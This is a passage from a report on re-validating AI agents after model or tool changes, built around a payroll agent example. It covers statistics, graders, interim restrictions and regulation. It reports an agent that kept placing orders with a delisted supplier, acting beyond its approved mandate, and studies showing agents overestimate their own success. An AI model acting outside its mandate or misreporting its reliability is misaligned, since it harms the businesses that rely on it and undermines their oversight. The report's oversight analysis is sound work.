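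Published results can have the same problem. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results that AI developers had reported. An OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while an Anthropic result was a count of tasks, with 30 attempts allowed at each. Neither number can be treated as a count of independent trials. If a developer reports "0 per cent" without the number of trials, the true figure may be a small number rounded down.

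Gao also counts variants of a case with different parameters separately from independent tasks. If the firm changes the bakery's name and raises one hourly wage, the resulting file is hardly a new test.

In most suites, repeated runs agree often but not always. A common approximation for their value is

n_eff = mk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of cases, k the number of runs of each and ρ the correlation between runs of the same case. Twenty cases run three times each, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth about 30 independent results. Another solution is to treat each task as one unit when calculating the margin of error. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, does this for live test runs by resampling whole tasks.

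Repeating a task measures how consistently an agent succeeds at it. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, suggest counting how often all the repeated attempts succeed. If an agent has a 90 per cent chance of getting a dismissal case right, a single run probably won't reveal that it sometimes fails, but it will succeed in all three of three runs only 73 per cent of the time.

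### Comparison with the old configuration

If the old configuration is still available, the firm can run both on the same cases. Cases on which they agree say nothing about which is better, so the comparison rests on the others. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) defines the difference between two versions as

μ = q₊ − q₋,

where q₊ is the share of cases that only the new version passes and q₋ the share that only the old one passes. If the versions are equally good, each disagreement is like the toss of a coin.

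In the earlier example, a new model gains six cases and loses three, so its score rises from 294 to 297. If gains and losses were equally likely, the chance of at least six gains in nine changes would be 25 per cent, so this is weak evidence of an improvement. If the model instead gained one case and lost eight, its score would fall to 287, and the chance of a split at least that bad would be 2 per cent. Comparing the two totals as if they came from separate sets of cases would give about 5 per cent, because it ignores that both versions faced the same cases.

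Finding no significant difference between the old and new versions doesn't show that the new one is as good. If they disagree on only two cases, the difference can't be significant, whichever version passes them. To limit the share of previously passed cases that the new version might fail, the firm can rerun those cases and apply the rule of three. If the new version passes all 294 cases that the old one passed, it probably fails fewer than about 1 per cent of such cases.

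The evidence is weaker if the firm uses the same cases to choose between versions and to validate the one it chooses. If it tries ten edits to the instructions, none of which helps, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will look better at the 5 per cent level (1 − 0.95¹⁰, assuming independent results). The firm should choose a version with one set of cases and confirm the choice with another.

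By July, the provider has retired the January model, and the new table has changed the correct answer in many of the 212 cases that use it. Comparing new results with the January log would also mix the effect of the model change with the effect of the table change.

### Counting January's results in part

The firm may not want to discard its 300 earlier results, and it can use Bayesian statistics to count them at less than full weight. The calculation starts from a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely before any tests. After testing, the mean estimate of the failure rate is (1 + failures) / (2 + cases).

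Suppose the firm runs 60 fresh cases with 1 failure and gives each January result a weight w between 0 and 1. The mean becomes

(1 + 6w + 1) / (2 + 300w + 60).

| Weight | January counts as | Mean failure rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 3.2% | About 8% |
| 0.2 | 60 cases, 1.2 failures | 2.6% | About 5% |
| 1 | 300 cases, 6 failures | 2.2% | About 4% |

The means are close, but the upper limits differ enough that the choice of weight can change the outcome. If the firm requires an upper limit below 5 per cent, the agent passes when the earlier evidence has full weight, narrowly fails at a weight of 0.2, and fails at zero. The firm therefore has to set the weight before seeing the fresh results.

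A firm that counts old results toward re-validation needs a reason for the weight it gives them. Results that the change could not have affected keep full weight, as in any partial retest. A fractional weight makes sense when the old results are probably relevant and the firm can estimate how relevant. For example, it may have tested the agent before and after five earlier updates from the same provider and found that the failure rate barely changed. An impression that the update "seems small" is not enough to justify a weight of 0.2.

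An unexplained change is a reason to give earlier results no weight. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that old logs can describe a changed agent only if everything outside the declared change has stayed the same. An undeclared change to a tool, or to the model served under the same name, violates this condition. If the firm's test prompts show in July that the model service has changed since January, and nobody knows how, the firm cannot tell which old results still apply. The January cases can still be used as tests, but their old results should not count.

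Even a well-supported weight on the January results can hide a new fault. If the agent failed 5 of the 60 fresh cases, the mean estimate would be 9.7 per cent without the January results and 3.3 per cent with all of them. An agent that still failed only 2 per cent of cases would fail at least 5 of 60 less than once in 100 such tests. The firm should conclude that the agent has changed and drop the old results.

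### Cases that can reveal a fault

Sixty passes are poor evidence if none of the cases could have exposed the likely fault. Once the firm has identified which abilities a change affects, it needs cases that test those abilities under difficult conditions. Hsu and colleagues want test scenarios to include requests near or outside the agent's scope, attempts to provoke prohibited actions, failed connections, conflicting instructions, outdated data and delayed handovers to a person. Their coverage record shows which conditions and safeguards the tests covered and which they missed. January's suite had no failed connections and no requests from outside the domain, so rerunning it would not test how the agent handles either.

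A random sample also tends to miss rare cases, even if errors in them are expensive. Pan and colleagues express the risk as

R ≈ P(violation) × E[severity | violation],

the chance of a violation multiplied by its average severity. Suppose one filing in 500 involves a large severance payment, the agent gets half of these wrong, and each error costs 40,000. The average cost is 40 per filing. If ordinary errors affect 2 per cent of filings and cost 100 each, they add only 2. Yet 300 random cases would contain no severance payment at all about 55 per cent of the time.

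Pan and colleagues therefore recommend concentrating tests where failures are more likely or more severe, and deliberately introducing faults. The firm could write 20 severance cases and make the rates tool time out in some of them. It must report these results separately, because a suite of hard cases will produce a higher failure rate than real work.

### Wrong answer keys and familiar test items

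The firm has to update the answer key for the new withholding table, but ordinary mistakes in the key also affect the score. If six of 300 expected answers are wrong, a perfect agent scores 98 per cent.

Staff tend to look for grading mistakes only among the failed cases, where the agent seems to have been treated unfairly. They therefore correct only the errors that lowered the score, so the corrected score is too high. The firm should also have someone recalculate a random sample of the passes.

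The grading software also needs testing. Gilda and Gilda describe a bug in their evaluation system that recorded every script failure as a success because a default setting in one programming language hid the real result. Their unit and integration tests missed the bug, and they found it only by examining the database. A payroll firm can guard against such bugs by inserting a few returns with known errors before each test and checking that the software rejects them all.

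Even private test cases can end up in a new model's training data, for example through copies in a shared code repository or a vendor's support files. Hsu and colleagues propose a hidden set of scenarios that changes over time, together with a review of unusual successes. A simple check is to write new cases after the model's release and compare its scores on new and old cases of similar difficulty. If the model passes 85 per cent of the new cases and 99 per cent of the old ones, the old score probably reflects familiarity with those cases.

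The firm can cause a similar problem without any leak. If it edits the instructions until the agent passes all 300 cases, the agent may handle those cases well and others no better than before. The firm should set aside some cases that nobody uses while adjusting the agent.

### Independent graders

If the payroll agent misunderstands the rule on tips and grades its own return, it will probably approve the mistake, and a second copy of the same model may too. Suppose the agent gets 2 per cent of returns wrong. If the grader's errors are independent of the agent's and it misses one wrong return in ten, 0.2 per cent of returns are wrong and approved. If the grader shares every misunderstanding, 2 per cent are. Pan and colleagues cite evidence that agents built on the same model often fail together, and warn against multiplying their failure rates.

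Gilda and Gilda classify grades from a model of the same family as self-assessment. This belongs to the lowest of four tiers of evidence, each with a ceiling on how much it can count:

| Tier | Kind of evidence | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | Grades from a language model or crowd workers | 0.70 |
| F1 | Structured marking scheme or automatic measure | 0.85 |
| F2 | Controlled evaluation by people | 0.95 |
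| F3 | Mathematical proof | 1.00 |

The ceilings apply whatever the sample size, so a thousand grades from a language model still count for at most 0.70. This is sound in principle, because more grades cannot remove a bias they all share, but the numbers have little support. Gilda and Gilda base 0.70 partly on a finding that models' written reasoning was faithful to how they reached their answers only 25 to 39 per cent of the time, which does not measure how accurately a model grades someone else's work. The order of the tiers can also be wrong for a particular task. A program that compares a filed return with a correct expected answer is more reliable than a tired accountant, but it is in a lower tier.

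Hsu and colleagues grade the independence of the tester instead. At Level 1, the institution compiles its documents and settings without running the agent. At Level 2, it tests the agent itself, and at Level 3, a qualified outside assessor runs the tests. An outsider has less reason to overlook a failure or repeat a run until it succeeds. But an outsider who uses the institution's outdated answer key will get the same wrong result. For an agent that files small employers' returns, it may help more to have an accountant who had no part in building it write the new cases.

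### The weakest link

Tests usually produce several scores, and averaging them can hide the one that matters. Gilda and Gilda give the example of a model that scores 0.92 on reasoning, 0.41 on factual accuracy, 0.95 on fluency and 0.88 on coherence. The mean of 0.79 suggests a competent system despite the low score for factual accuracy. They recommend using the minimum, called weakest-link aggregation, when failure on one measure undermines the others, as when wrong facts make a fluent answer useless.

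Ranking models by minimum score instead of mean score can completely change which ones place highest. Gilda and Gilda ranked 54 models both ways on ten tests from HELM Lite, a public leaderboard, and the two top-five lists had no model in common.

Gilda and Gilda defend using the minimum score as the default only for safety-critical uses. One objection is that the minimum gives a model no credit for excelling on nine measures out of ten. They reply that the minimum is one end of a range, with the mean in the middle and the maximum at the other end, and that evaluators should state which point they chose. For unrelated abilities, such as performance in English and in Spanish, they accept a more lenient method.

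Scores can be compared only if they are on the same scale. In the HELM Lite data, a typical weakest score was 0.26 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference text. This does not mean that 26 per cent of the translations were correct, so such a minimum may reflect the choice of measure more than a weakness in the model.

The lowest group score also tends to fall as the number of groups rises. Suppose an agent's true pass rate is 95 per cent in each of ten groups, and the firm tests 20 cases per group. The chance that at least one group scores 85 per cent or lower is 54 per cent. A firm that looked only at the lowest score would often investigate a fault that did not exist.

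Even the lowest score on any single step can overstate how well an agent performs the whole task. A payroll return is right only if the lookup, the calculation and the submission are all right. If each step succeeds 98 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole return succeeds only about 94 per cent of the time. A test of complete returns measures that success rate directly.

The rule works better for the quality of evidence. Hsu and colleagues assign separate assurance levels to the claims about autonomy, domain, actions and controls, and the headline level is the lowest of the four. If an outsider has tested the payroll agent's permissions but nobody has tested its spending cap, the headline stays at Level 1. The firm can then see which claim needs stronger evidence.

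### The agent's own confidence

Asking the agent whether it can still do the work would be much cheaper than testing it. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, measured how far such answers can be trusted. They had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks, then asked an agent built on the same model to review each solution and estimate the chance that it was correct:

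| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so random guessing scores 0.5. The estimates were much too high on average and barely separated good solutions from bad ones.

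Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the share of failed solutions that were given at least a 70 per cent chance of being correct from 72 to 45 per cent. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction lowered the estimates for correct and incorrect solutions by about the same amount, so it did not help the model tell them apart. Using another company's model as the reviewer did not remove the overconfidence either. Agreement between models did not make their predictions reliable. Before any attempt, all three models predicted the same outcome for 87 per cent of tasks, but only 13 per cent of these shared predictions were right.

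Some models make better decisions after experiencing failure, but others do not. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of nine programming contracts. A success earned a dollar, a failure cost a dollar, and each model could solve about half of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profit rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and made almost nothing. Every model still overestimated its chances after eight contracts. Their decisions were sensible given these estimates, so the losses came mainly from overconfidence.

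Training can improve the estimates. Hathidara trained a small 7-billion-parameter model to predict whether its current attempt would succeed, rewarding estimates that matched the outcome. On recorded attempts in three simulated environments, the ranking score rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. Part of this gain came from simple cues, since output length and the number of steps so far predicted success about as well in two of the environments. In live runs, the trained agent could tell which tasks it would probably fail, but it was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A firm with one payroll return to file mainly needs to know whether that particular attempt is good.

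These studies cover programming and simulated tasks, and the models in the first two date from 2025 or earlier, so a newer model may judge its own payroll work better. The firm can find out only by comparing the model's estimates with graded results. Those results already give the failure rate, so the estimates add nothing to that calculation, but they can still help an accountant decide which returns to check first.

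### A few live successes or a provider's benchmark

A few successes in live work prove little, even when somebody has checked them. After three correct returns, the 95 per cent upper limit on the agent's failure rate is 63 per cent, and after twenty it is still 14 per cent. Live work also tests only the rules that apply to the clients who happen to need a return, so correct returns for twenty bakeries with salaried staff are no evidence that the agent can handle pensions. And any error the agent makes is in a real tax return.

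A provider's benchmark score measures the model more than the agent, because it comes from other tasks and usually from different software, without the firm's tools or permissions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) argues that greater capability does not automatically bring reliability, so reliability needs its own evaluation. Hsu and colleagues allow that a strong product result can reduce what a deployment must demonstrate itself, but they don't say by how much. For payroll, a good score on a tax benchmark is a reason to test the new model first, but the firm can't tell from it whether the agent will confuse two columns in the ledger.

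### Re-validating the payroll agent

The following results are invented. Before running any tests on 20 July, the firm writes down three conditions. First, the upper limit on the failure rate must be below 5 per cent for the whole suite, which allows 8 failures in 300 cases. Second, it must be below 15 per cent for each group of cases, which requires 19 cases with no failures or 30 with one. Third, a single payment to a wrong account or prohibited action stops the process. The 15 per cent threshold is loose, but a 5 per cent threshold would require at least 59 cases in every group.

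The firm gives the January results zero weight because the new model could affect any case. An accountant who did not help build the agent corrects the expected answers for the new table, and a colleague recalculates 30 randomly chosen answers. The firm then feeds five returns with known errors to the grading software, which rejects all five.

In the first run, the agent passes 294 of 300 cases, the same number as in January. It passes three cases that the old agent failed and fails three that the old agent passed. The three new failures are a concern even though the total is unchanged, because they all involve employees who left during the month. Their ledger tables contain an empty column, and the agent has read gross pay as net.

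The firm changes the instructions so that the agent identifies columns by name. This creates a new configuration, so the first run no longer counts as evidence for it. The accountant writes 100 new cases: 60 with starters and leavers, 20 with tips, and 20 with salaried staff whose monthly wages are above 8,000, where the new table differs from the old. The agent then runs all 400 cases:

| Group | Old cases passed | New cases passed | Upper limit on failure rate |
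|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried staff only | 140 of 140 | 20 of 20 | 1.9% |
| Hourly staff | 91 of 92 | None written | 5.1% |
| Starters and leavers | 38 of 40 | 59 of 60 | 7.7%, from the new cases alone |
| Pension schemes | 24 of 24 | None written | 11.7% |
| Tips | 4 of 4 | 20 of 20 | 11.7% |

The new cases matter most for starters and leavers, because the firm used the old cases to find and repair the fault. On the old suite, the agent passes 297 of 300. Even if the firm also counts the three repaired cases as failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3.9 per cent. No run breaks a floor, so the agent meets all three conditions.

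The agent has run 700 cases in total, but most of the effort is human. If writing and checking a new case takes 15 minutes, the 100 new ones take 25 hours. The firm can reuse these cases after the next change, as long as it sets some aside while adjusting the agent.

The firm adds a new entry to the validation record and leaves January's entry unchanged. The new entry covers returns under the rules in force from 1 June and now includes tips. It still excludes employer housing and foreign branches, since the agent has run no cases with either. Its coverage of starters and leavers expires on 1 September, when the tax authority's new form takes effect.

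## What the agent may do until it has been re-validated

Suppose the accounting firm starts writing and checking new test cases on 20 July and finishes on 29 July, and 40 clients need their June returns filed by 31 July. Pausing the agent until the tests are complete would leave the firm two days for all 40 returns, but if the agent keeps filing as usual, some of them may be wrong. The firm can also let the agent do part of the work, depending on what may have changed and how much a wrong return would cost.

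### Valid, restricted and suspended

An agent's validation in a domain can be valid, restricted or suspended. While it is valid, the agent may do everything in the recorded scope. While it is restricted, the agent may do only some of that work, or needs a person's approval for it. While it is suspended, the agent may do nothing in that domain, though it may keep working in others. The Pending Revalidation state that Narayanan and Nagaraj propose is a form of suspension.

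US bank supervisors described a state between full use and a ban long before banks had LLM agents. Their guidance on model risk (OCC, 2011) told banks to bar a model with significant deficiencies, or allow it "only under very tight constraints", until they had resolved the problems. The Federal Reserve's letter of April 2026, which replaced that guidance, accepts that a bank may have to use a model before validation is complete because of an urgent business need. The bank should then tell the people affected about the model's limitations and decide on controls, such as limits on its use or closer monitoring. Supervisors wrote both texts for statistical models, but the payroll firm has the same problem in July.

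The firm could use these rules to move its agent between states:

| Move | Cause |
|---|---|
| Valid to restricted | The validity window ends, test prompts suggest a new model, or a known change affects an identifiable part of the work |
| Valid to suspended | The agent breaks a floor, or nobody can tell which work a change affects |
| Restricted to suspended | The agent fails a retest, or the restriction reaches its end date without one |
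| Suspended to restricted | The firm has found the cause and can keep the affected work away from the agent |
| Restricted or suspended to valid | The agent passes the tests that the firm specified in advance |

Software can tighten a restriction immediately, because a mistaken restriction usually wastes only a few hours of work. Loosening a restriction should require approval from a named person who has read the test results. Each restriction also needs an end date, or the firm may get used to it and never run the retest.

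The firm can use the groups in its test suite to decide which returns the agent may still file. In the first run with the new model, all three new failures involved employees who had left during the month. The firm could let the agent file for employers that had no starters or leavers and pay nobody more than 8,000 a month, since the old and new tables are the same up to that wage. Accountants would prepare the other returns. The agent must use the instructions from that first run, because the repaired ones will not be tested until 29 July.

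### Read-only work, approval and handover

The firm can let the agent read ledgers, calculate and draft returns, but leave every submission to an accountant. Hsu and colleagues class drafting, unlike submission, as fully reversible. Withdrawing the agent's filing credential enforces this limit more reliably than instructing it not to file, because the instruction leaves it able to file. But if the accountant copies a wrong figure from the draft, the tax authority receives the same wrong return as if the agent had filed it. Read-only access to sensitive data, such as wages, also carries risks.

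Alternatively, the agent can complete each return and wait for a person to approve it. Hsu and colleagues argue that, judged by its actions, a fully autonomous read-only agent carries less risk than one that drafts a bank transfer for one-click approval. Approval protects the client only if the person examines the return. They cite automation research that found that people supervising a competent system become slow, disengaged and prone to approving by reflex. An accountant who knows that the agent got 98 per cent of January's cases right may also start approving returns by reflex.

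Hsu and colleagues suggest measuring how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject what the agent proposes. They also describe testing reviewers directly by inserting wrong proposals, which the software intercepts before they take effect. Suppose the firm hides 20 wrong returns among the drafts and its accountant catches 14. The observed catch rate is 70 per cent, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 46 to 88 per cent. The inserted errors should resemble the suspected fault, such as using gross pay instead of net.

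The firm can also hand the work to another agent or a person. The other agent needs a current validation that covers the request and must not share the suspected fault. For example, if both agents read the ledger through the same tool, both may confuse the same columns. An accountant who has left payroll to the agent since January may be out of practice and need extra time.

Full suspension makes sense when the agent has fallen below a required minimum or when the fault could affect any of its work in the domain. It is also the easiest restriction to enforce, because the firm can revoke all the agent's credentials for the domain. If the fault is narrower, full suspension can mean that returns the agent would have filed correctly are filed late.

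### When to check before acting

Let q be the chance that the validation no longer holds, L the extra loss if the agent acts anyway, and c the cost of checking first. Acting without a check has an expected extra loss of qL, so the firm should check when

qL > c, or equivalently q > c / L.

Suppose a wrong return costs the firm $600 in penalties and corrections, and an accountant can prepare a return by hand for $100. A fault that makes all 40 returns wrong would cost $24,000. If the firm had known about the fault, it could have prepared the returns by hand for $4,000, so L is $20,000. If a check costs $500, the threshold is 500/20,000, or 2.5 per cent.

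If there are 1.5 relevant changes a year, as assumed earlier, q exceeds the 2.5 per cent threshold about six days after a test. After 189 days without news of a change, q is 54 per cent, so the firm should check.

The result depends on how many returns rely on the check. For a single return, the loss L is only $500 and the threshold is 100 per cent, so a $500 check would never be worth its cost. The firm should therefore add up the losses on all the returns it expects to file before the next check.

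The rule assumes that the check always gives the right answer. Suppose instead that it detects a share d of lapsed validations and wrongly rejects a share f of sound ones, and that each wrong rejection costs F. The threshold becomes

q > (c + fF) / (dL + fF).

If d is 80 per cent, f is 5 per cent and F is the $4,000 cost of preparing every return by hand, the threshold rises from 2.5 to 4.3 per cent. The firm also has to estimate L. If L is between $5,000 and $80,000, the threshold for a perfect check is between 10 and 0.6 per cent. A q of 54 per cent is above that whole range, so the firm should check and doesn't need a precise estimate of L.

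The same reasoning helps to choose an interim state when the firm cannot finish checking before the deadline. Suppose approval costs $25 per return and the accountant catches 80 per cent of the errors:

| Interim choice | Expected cost if q is 54% | Expected cost if q is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| The agent files alone | $12,960 | $1,200 |
| A person approves each return | $3,592 | $1,240 |
| Accountants prepare every return | $4,000 | $4,000 |

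At 54 per cent, approval is the cheapest choice only if the accountant catches about 77 per cent or more of the errors. The test with 20 inserted returns was too small to show whether the accountant does, so the firm might reasonably prepare the returns by hand. At 5 per cent, letting the agent file alone costs about the same as approval. All these figures are based on the assumption that a fault would spoil every return, which overstates the loss from a fault that affects only leavers.

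### Irreversible actions

If the firm can undo an action, it can sometimes act first and check afterwards. L is then the cost of undoing the action plus any harm done in the meantime. An incorrect note in a client's file may take a few minutes to fix. Hsu and colleagues class such internal notes as reversible, a trade with a cancellation window as partially reversible, and a completed bank transfer as irreversible.

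For an irreversible payment that could lose $1 million, a $500 check is worth its cost once q reaches 0.05 per cent. At 1.5 relevant changes a year, that happens about three hours after a test. No practical schedule of retests can keep q below this threshold, so a person has to examine each payment. The average loss is also a poor guide if a single error could put the firm out of business. In that case, a fixed rule that prohibits the action without approval protects the firm better than a formula that balances this loss against many small savings.

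The firm can often separate the irreversible step from the rest of the task. In July, the agent can draft the 40 returns while testing continues, and the software can hold them until 30 July. If the firm has edited the instructions in the meantime, the validated version should recalculate the drafts before submitting them. Waiting does little harm until the deadline approaches, and it lets the firm see the test results before deciding what to do.

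### Too many triggers

A firm that suspends an agent after every change may rarely get to use it. If each trigger takes three working days to clear, 20 triggers a year remove about 60 of 250 working days. The software project with 80 library changes a year would lose 240 days if each change led to a separate suspension.

Shared platforms can make this worse. Under the scheme that Hsu and colleagues propose, a breach of a platform's limits, or a material change to the platform, voids the Profile of every agent that relies on it. This is logical because the agents share the affected controls, but one update could put thousands of agents out of use at once. The institution would need enough staff to do the agents' work by hand, or a way to update the platform in stages.

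Waivers relieve the pressure, but they can become a habit. If 19 of the last 20 triggers proved harmless, a busy manager may approve the next waiver without reading what changed. Hsu and colleagues offer three responses to an agent whose limits nobody has specified: fill the gap, suspend the agent's work, or document that the institution accepts a high risk. The payroll firm could apply the third to waivers by requiring a named person to record the reason, the affected work and an expiry date. It could also retest a random sample of waived changes to see how often the manager was wrong.

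The OCC's 2011 guidance advises that a model probably needs revision if people often override it by rejecting its output, or if their overrides consistently improve the results. Similarly, if people often waive a trigger and later tests show they were right to do so, the payroll firm can narrow that trigger.

But a firm needs a long record to justify dropping a trigger. After 40 retests without a lapse, the 95 per cent upper limit on the chance that the next trigger signals a real lapse is still about 7 per cent. It takes 119 such retests to bring that limit below the 2.5 per cent threshold. A small firm would need years to complete that many, so it is better to narrow the trigger to the work a change could affect. Firms can also decide in advance which changes may go ahead under stated conditions, an approach that medical regulators have developed in detail.

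### Competence and authority

Passing the tests again shows that the agent can do the work, but not that the business still wants it to. If someone enables the payroll agent to pay tax from clients' bank accounts without first asking the clients, it might pass every test of correct payment even though no client agreed to this.

Claudia Koon Ghee Wee, an independent researcher on AI governance, argues that an agent's authority should stay limited to the last mandate the business expressly approved. In her example, an agent may place orders of up to £50,000 each with approved suppliers. At first it checks a live supplier register before every order. To reduce delays, an update that passes technical review lets it use the approval status stored when each supplier was first registered. Months later, a supplier fails due diligence and is removed from the register, but the agent orders another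 £40,000 of goods from it.

The account, credentials and spending limit did not change, but the business had granted them on the assumption that the agent would check the register. Wee concludes that the business should have reviewed the mandate when the update removed the live check, long before the disputed order. She distinguishes reviewing whether a change is fit to deploy (a release review) from reviewing how much discretion the business wants to give the agent (a mandate review).

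The two reviews also use different baselines. If a release review compares each version mainly with the one before it, small losses can accumulate. For example, ten updates that each lower the pass rate by one percentage point could take it from 98 to 88 per cent without any single update looking serious. A mandate review compares the current system with the one the business approved.

The supplier example does not fully separate authority from competence, because a better test would also have caught the fault. The updated agent would fail a regression test with a supplier that was approved at registration and later removed, but someone has to think of including that case. A written list of the safeguards behind the mandate would make it easier to notice when an update removes one, even if no test covers it.

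Wee recommends that this record state the agent's purpose, the limits on its discretion, the safeguards behind those limits and the kinds of change the business expects. It should also name the approved version and an owner, usually the budget holder. A security patch, or a new model that passes the same evaluations, might leave the mandate intact. Removing the supplier check, widening access to payments or passing purchasing decisions to another agent would send the mandate back to the owner. Wee gives no evidence on how many unwanted actions this proposal would prevent.

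She supports it with an analogy from agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others. Under section 3.09 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an American summary of that law, an agent's actual authority can end without anyone revoking it. It ends when the agent should reasonably conclude from new circumstances that the principal (the person the agent acts for) would no longer consent.

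The rule doesn't apply directly to AI. Wee cites the legal scholar Deborah DeMott, who argues that an AI agent is an instrument and not an agent in the legal sense. The analogy is also weak in practice because the rule relies on the agent to recognise that circumstances have changed. Software that reads a stored approval may have no information showing that they have, so the business needs a person to make the judgement.

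A business that withdraws an agent's authority internally may still be bound by the agent's orders, because a supplier who sees the same account and ordering channel may reasonably believe that an order is genuine. American law calls this apparent authority, and English law has a similar doctrine. Suspending an agent should therefore include disabling its credentials and, where necessary, telling the people who deal with it. Wee suggests that businesses agree with key suppliers on how to attribute automated orders and how soon the business must give written notice when it narrows an agent's mandate.

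### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most detailed official scheme for approving changes in advance. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices can use it. The manufacturer submits a plan that describes the intended changes, their benefits and risks, and the methods for developing, testing and introducing them. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device.

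Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make a listed change without a new submission if it follows the agreed methods. If it departs from those methods, it will probably need a new submission. If the change is not on the list, the manufacturer has to assess it under the ordinary rules for modified devices. The FDA recommends listing only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.

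The plan must set acceptance criteria in advance. If a change fails them and the failure cannot be resolved, the manufacturer records the failure and does not introduce the change. The manufacturer may test again if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan, but may not simply repeat a test until it passes. The tests should also compare the modified device with both its original and its latest version, to catch losses that build up across versions and that a release review can miss.

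A payroll firm could use such a plan for edits to its instructions or for a new withholding table. It could not use one for unannounced model changes, because the scheme assumes that the manufacturer controls when a change takes effect. The plans have a basis in statute, but the FDA's recommendations are non-binding. Mirto and colleagues note that the FDA's separate guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their life is still a draft.

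### The EU AI Act

Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system that has been substantially modified must undergo a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the law's requirements. This applies even if the current user keeps using the system. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider specified and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. Recital 128, which explains the rule, gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance. A new intended purpose also calls for a new assessment.

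It is often hard to tell whether a modification is substantial. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a European think tank, considers a retailer that uses AI to rank job applicants. If the retailer also starts using it to assess employees for promotion, and adds their performance data and a video analysis feature, the modification is probably substantial. If the vendor only replaces the underlying model, that depends partly on whether the first assessment anticipated such an update. CERRE points out that providers can influence how often they need a new assessment by how broadly they define the first one.

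Assessing one system at a time can also miss faults in how connected systems work together. In CERRE's hospital example, one system estimates each patient's surgical risk, and another uses that estimate to set the threshold for warnings after the operation. An update improves the risk estimates for elderly patients and stays within its approved plan. The warning system may then perform worse, even though nobody has changed it, because it receives estimates unlike those it was validated on. The hospital therefore needs to retest the connected systems together.

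General-purpose systems usually have no initial conformity assessment to compare a change with. An agent could also start doing high-risk work without anyone deciding to use it for that purpose. CERRE says the Act's rule on changes of purpose is poorly suited to this case and asks for further guidance. It also warns that a low threshold would make many companies legally responsible as providers. CERRE's members include companies with an interest in that question, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among those that gave the series support or input.

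The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg in *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the postponed deadlines are 2 December 2027 for systems classified as high-risk by their use and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The payroll agent is probably not high-risk, because it doesn't select or evaluate employees.

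### US banks

The OCC's 2011 text called for a review of each model at least once a year, and for validation after material changes. For the annual review, a bank could sometimes confirm its earlier work instead of fully retesting the model. But the text also described full validation at a fixed interval as generally good practice.

The 2026 guidance, SR 26-2, removed the annual minimum. When and how often a model is validated now depends on its purpose and method, how often and how extensively it changes, and practical constraints. The guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for failing to follow it.

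The guidance excludes agents, but a footnote tells banks to use their own risk management practices to choose suitable controls for systems it excludes. A bank with a payroll agent therefore still has to manage the risk, but the guidance prescribes no interval or test. According to Davis Polk's *Visual Memo*, the agencies promised to request information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". The request was still pending on 9 July 2026, when the consultancy CRA published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI*.

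These rules and the two proposals differ in whether they use elapsed time, a change or both:

| Rule or proposal | Clock | Change | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCC, 2011 | Review at least once a year | Validation after material changes | Replaced in April 2026 |
| Federal Reserve, SR 26-2 | No fixed interval | Changes help determine the timing | Guidance; excludes agents |
| FDA change plans | No fixed interval for re-authorisation | Significant changes outside the plan probably need a new submission | Non-binding guidance with a basis in statute |
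| EU AI Act, Article 43(4) | None in this provision | New assessment after a substantial modification | Law; high-risk duties postponed |
| Hsu and colleagues | A stated validity period | A list of changes that void or narrow the Profile | Working draft |
| Wee | None | Review when a listed safeguard changes | Proposal |

In all three official texts currently in force, the main trigger for re-validation is a change. That trigger works only if the organisation learns of the change, which is a reason for the payroll firm to keep a validity window as well.

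### Notice from vendors

Contracts can help a company learn of changes in time. Legal 500's *Managing AI After Approval* (2026) warns that a vendor may replace the model, gain access to more customer data or switch on new features after a company has approved a product. It adds that existing contracts may not require adequate notice or give the company a meaningful right to assess the change. It recommends keeping each notice with the decision that followed, so the company can later show why it continued or stopped using the system.

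The notice period should depend on how long a retest takes. The payroll firm needs nine days, so a week's notice would leave its agent without a current validation for at least two days. Thirty days would leave time to repair a fault and test again. The firm should also ask the vendor to keep the old version available during the notice period.

The contract should specify which changes require notice, including changes to model versions, data formats, the meaning of fields, safety filters and default settings. If it only requires notice of "material changes", the vendor decides which changes qualify, and it may not know that the firm's agent relies on the order of two columns. For urgent security fixes, the vendor could give notice when it makes the change, and the firm could restrict the agent until a short test is complete.

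A customer may also need the vendor's help after an incident. Legal 500 notes that an investigation can depend on a contractual right to technical records and cooperation. If the payroll firm discovers in September that a return prepared in July was wrong, those records may be the only way to find out which model prepared it and which other returns need checking.
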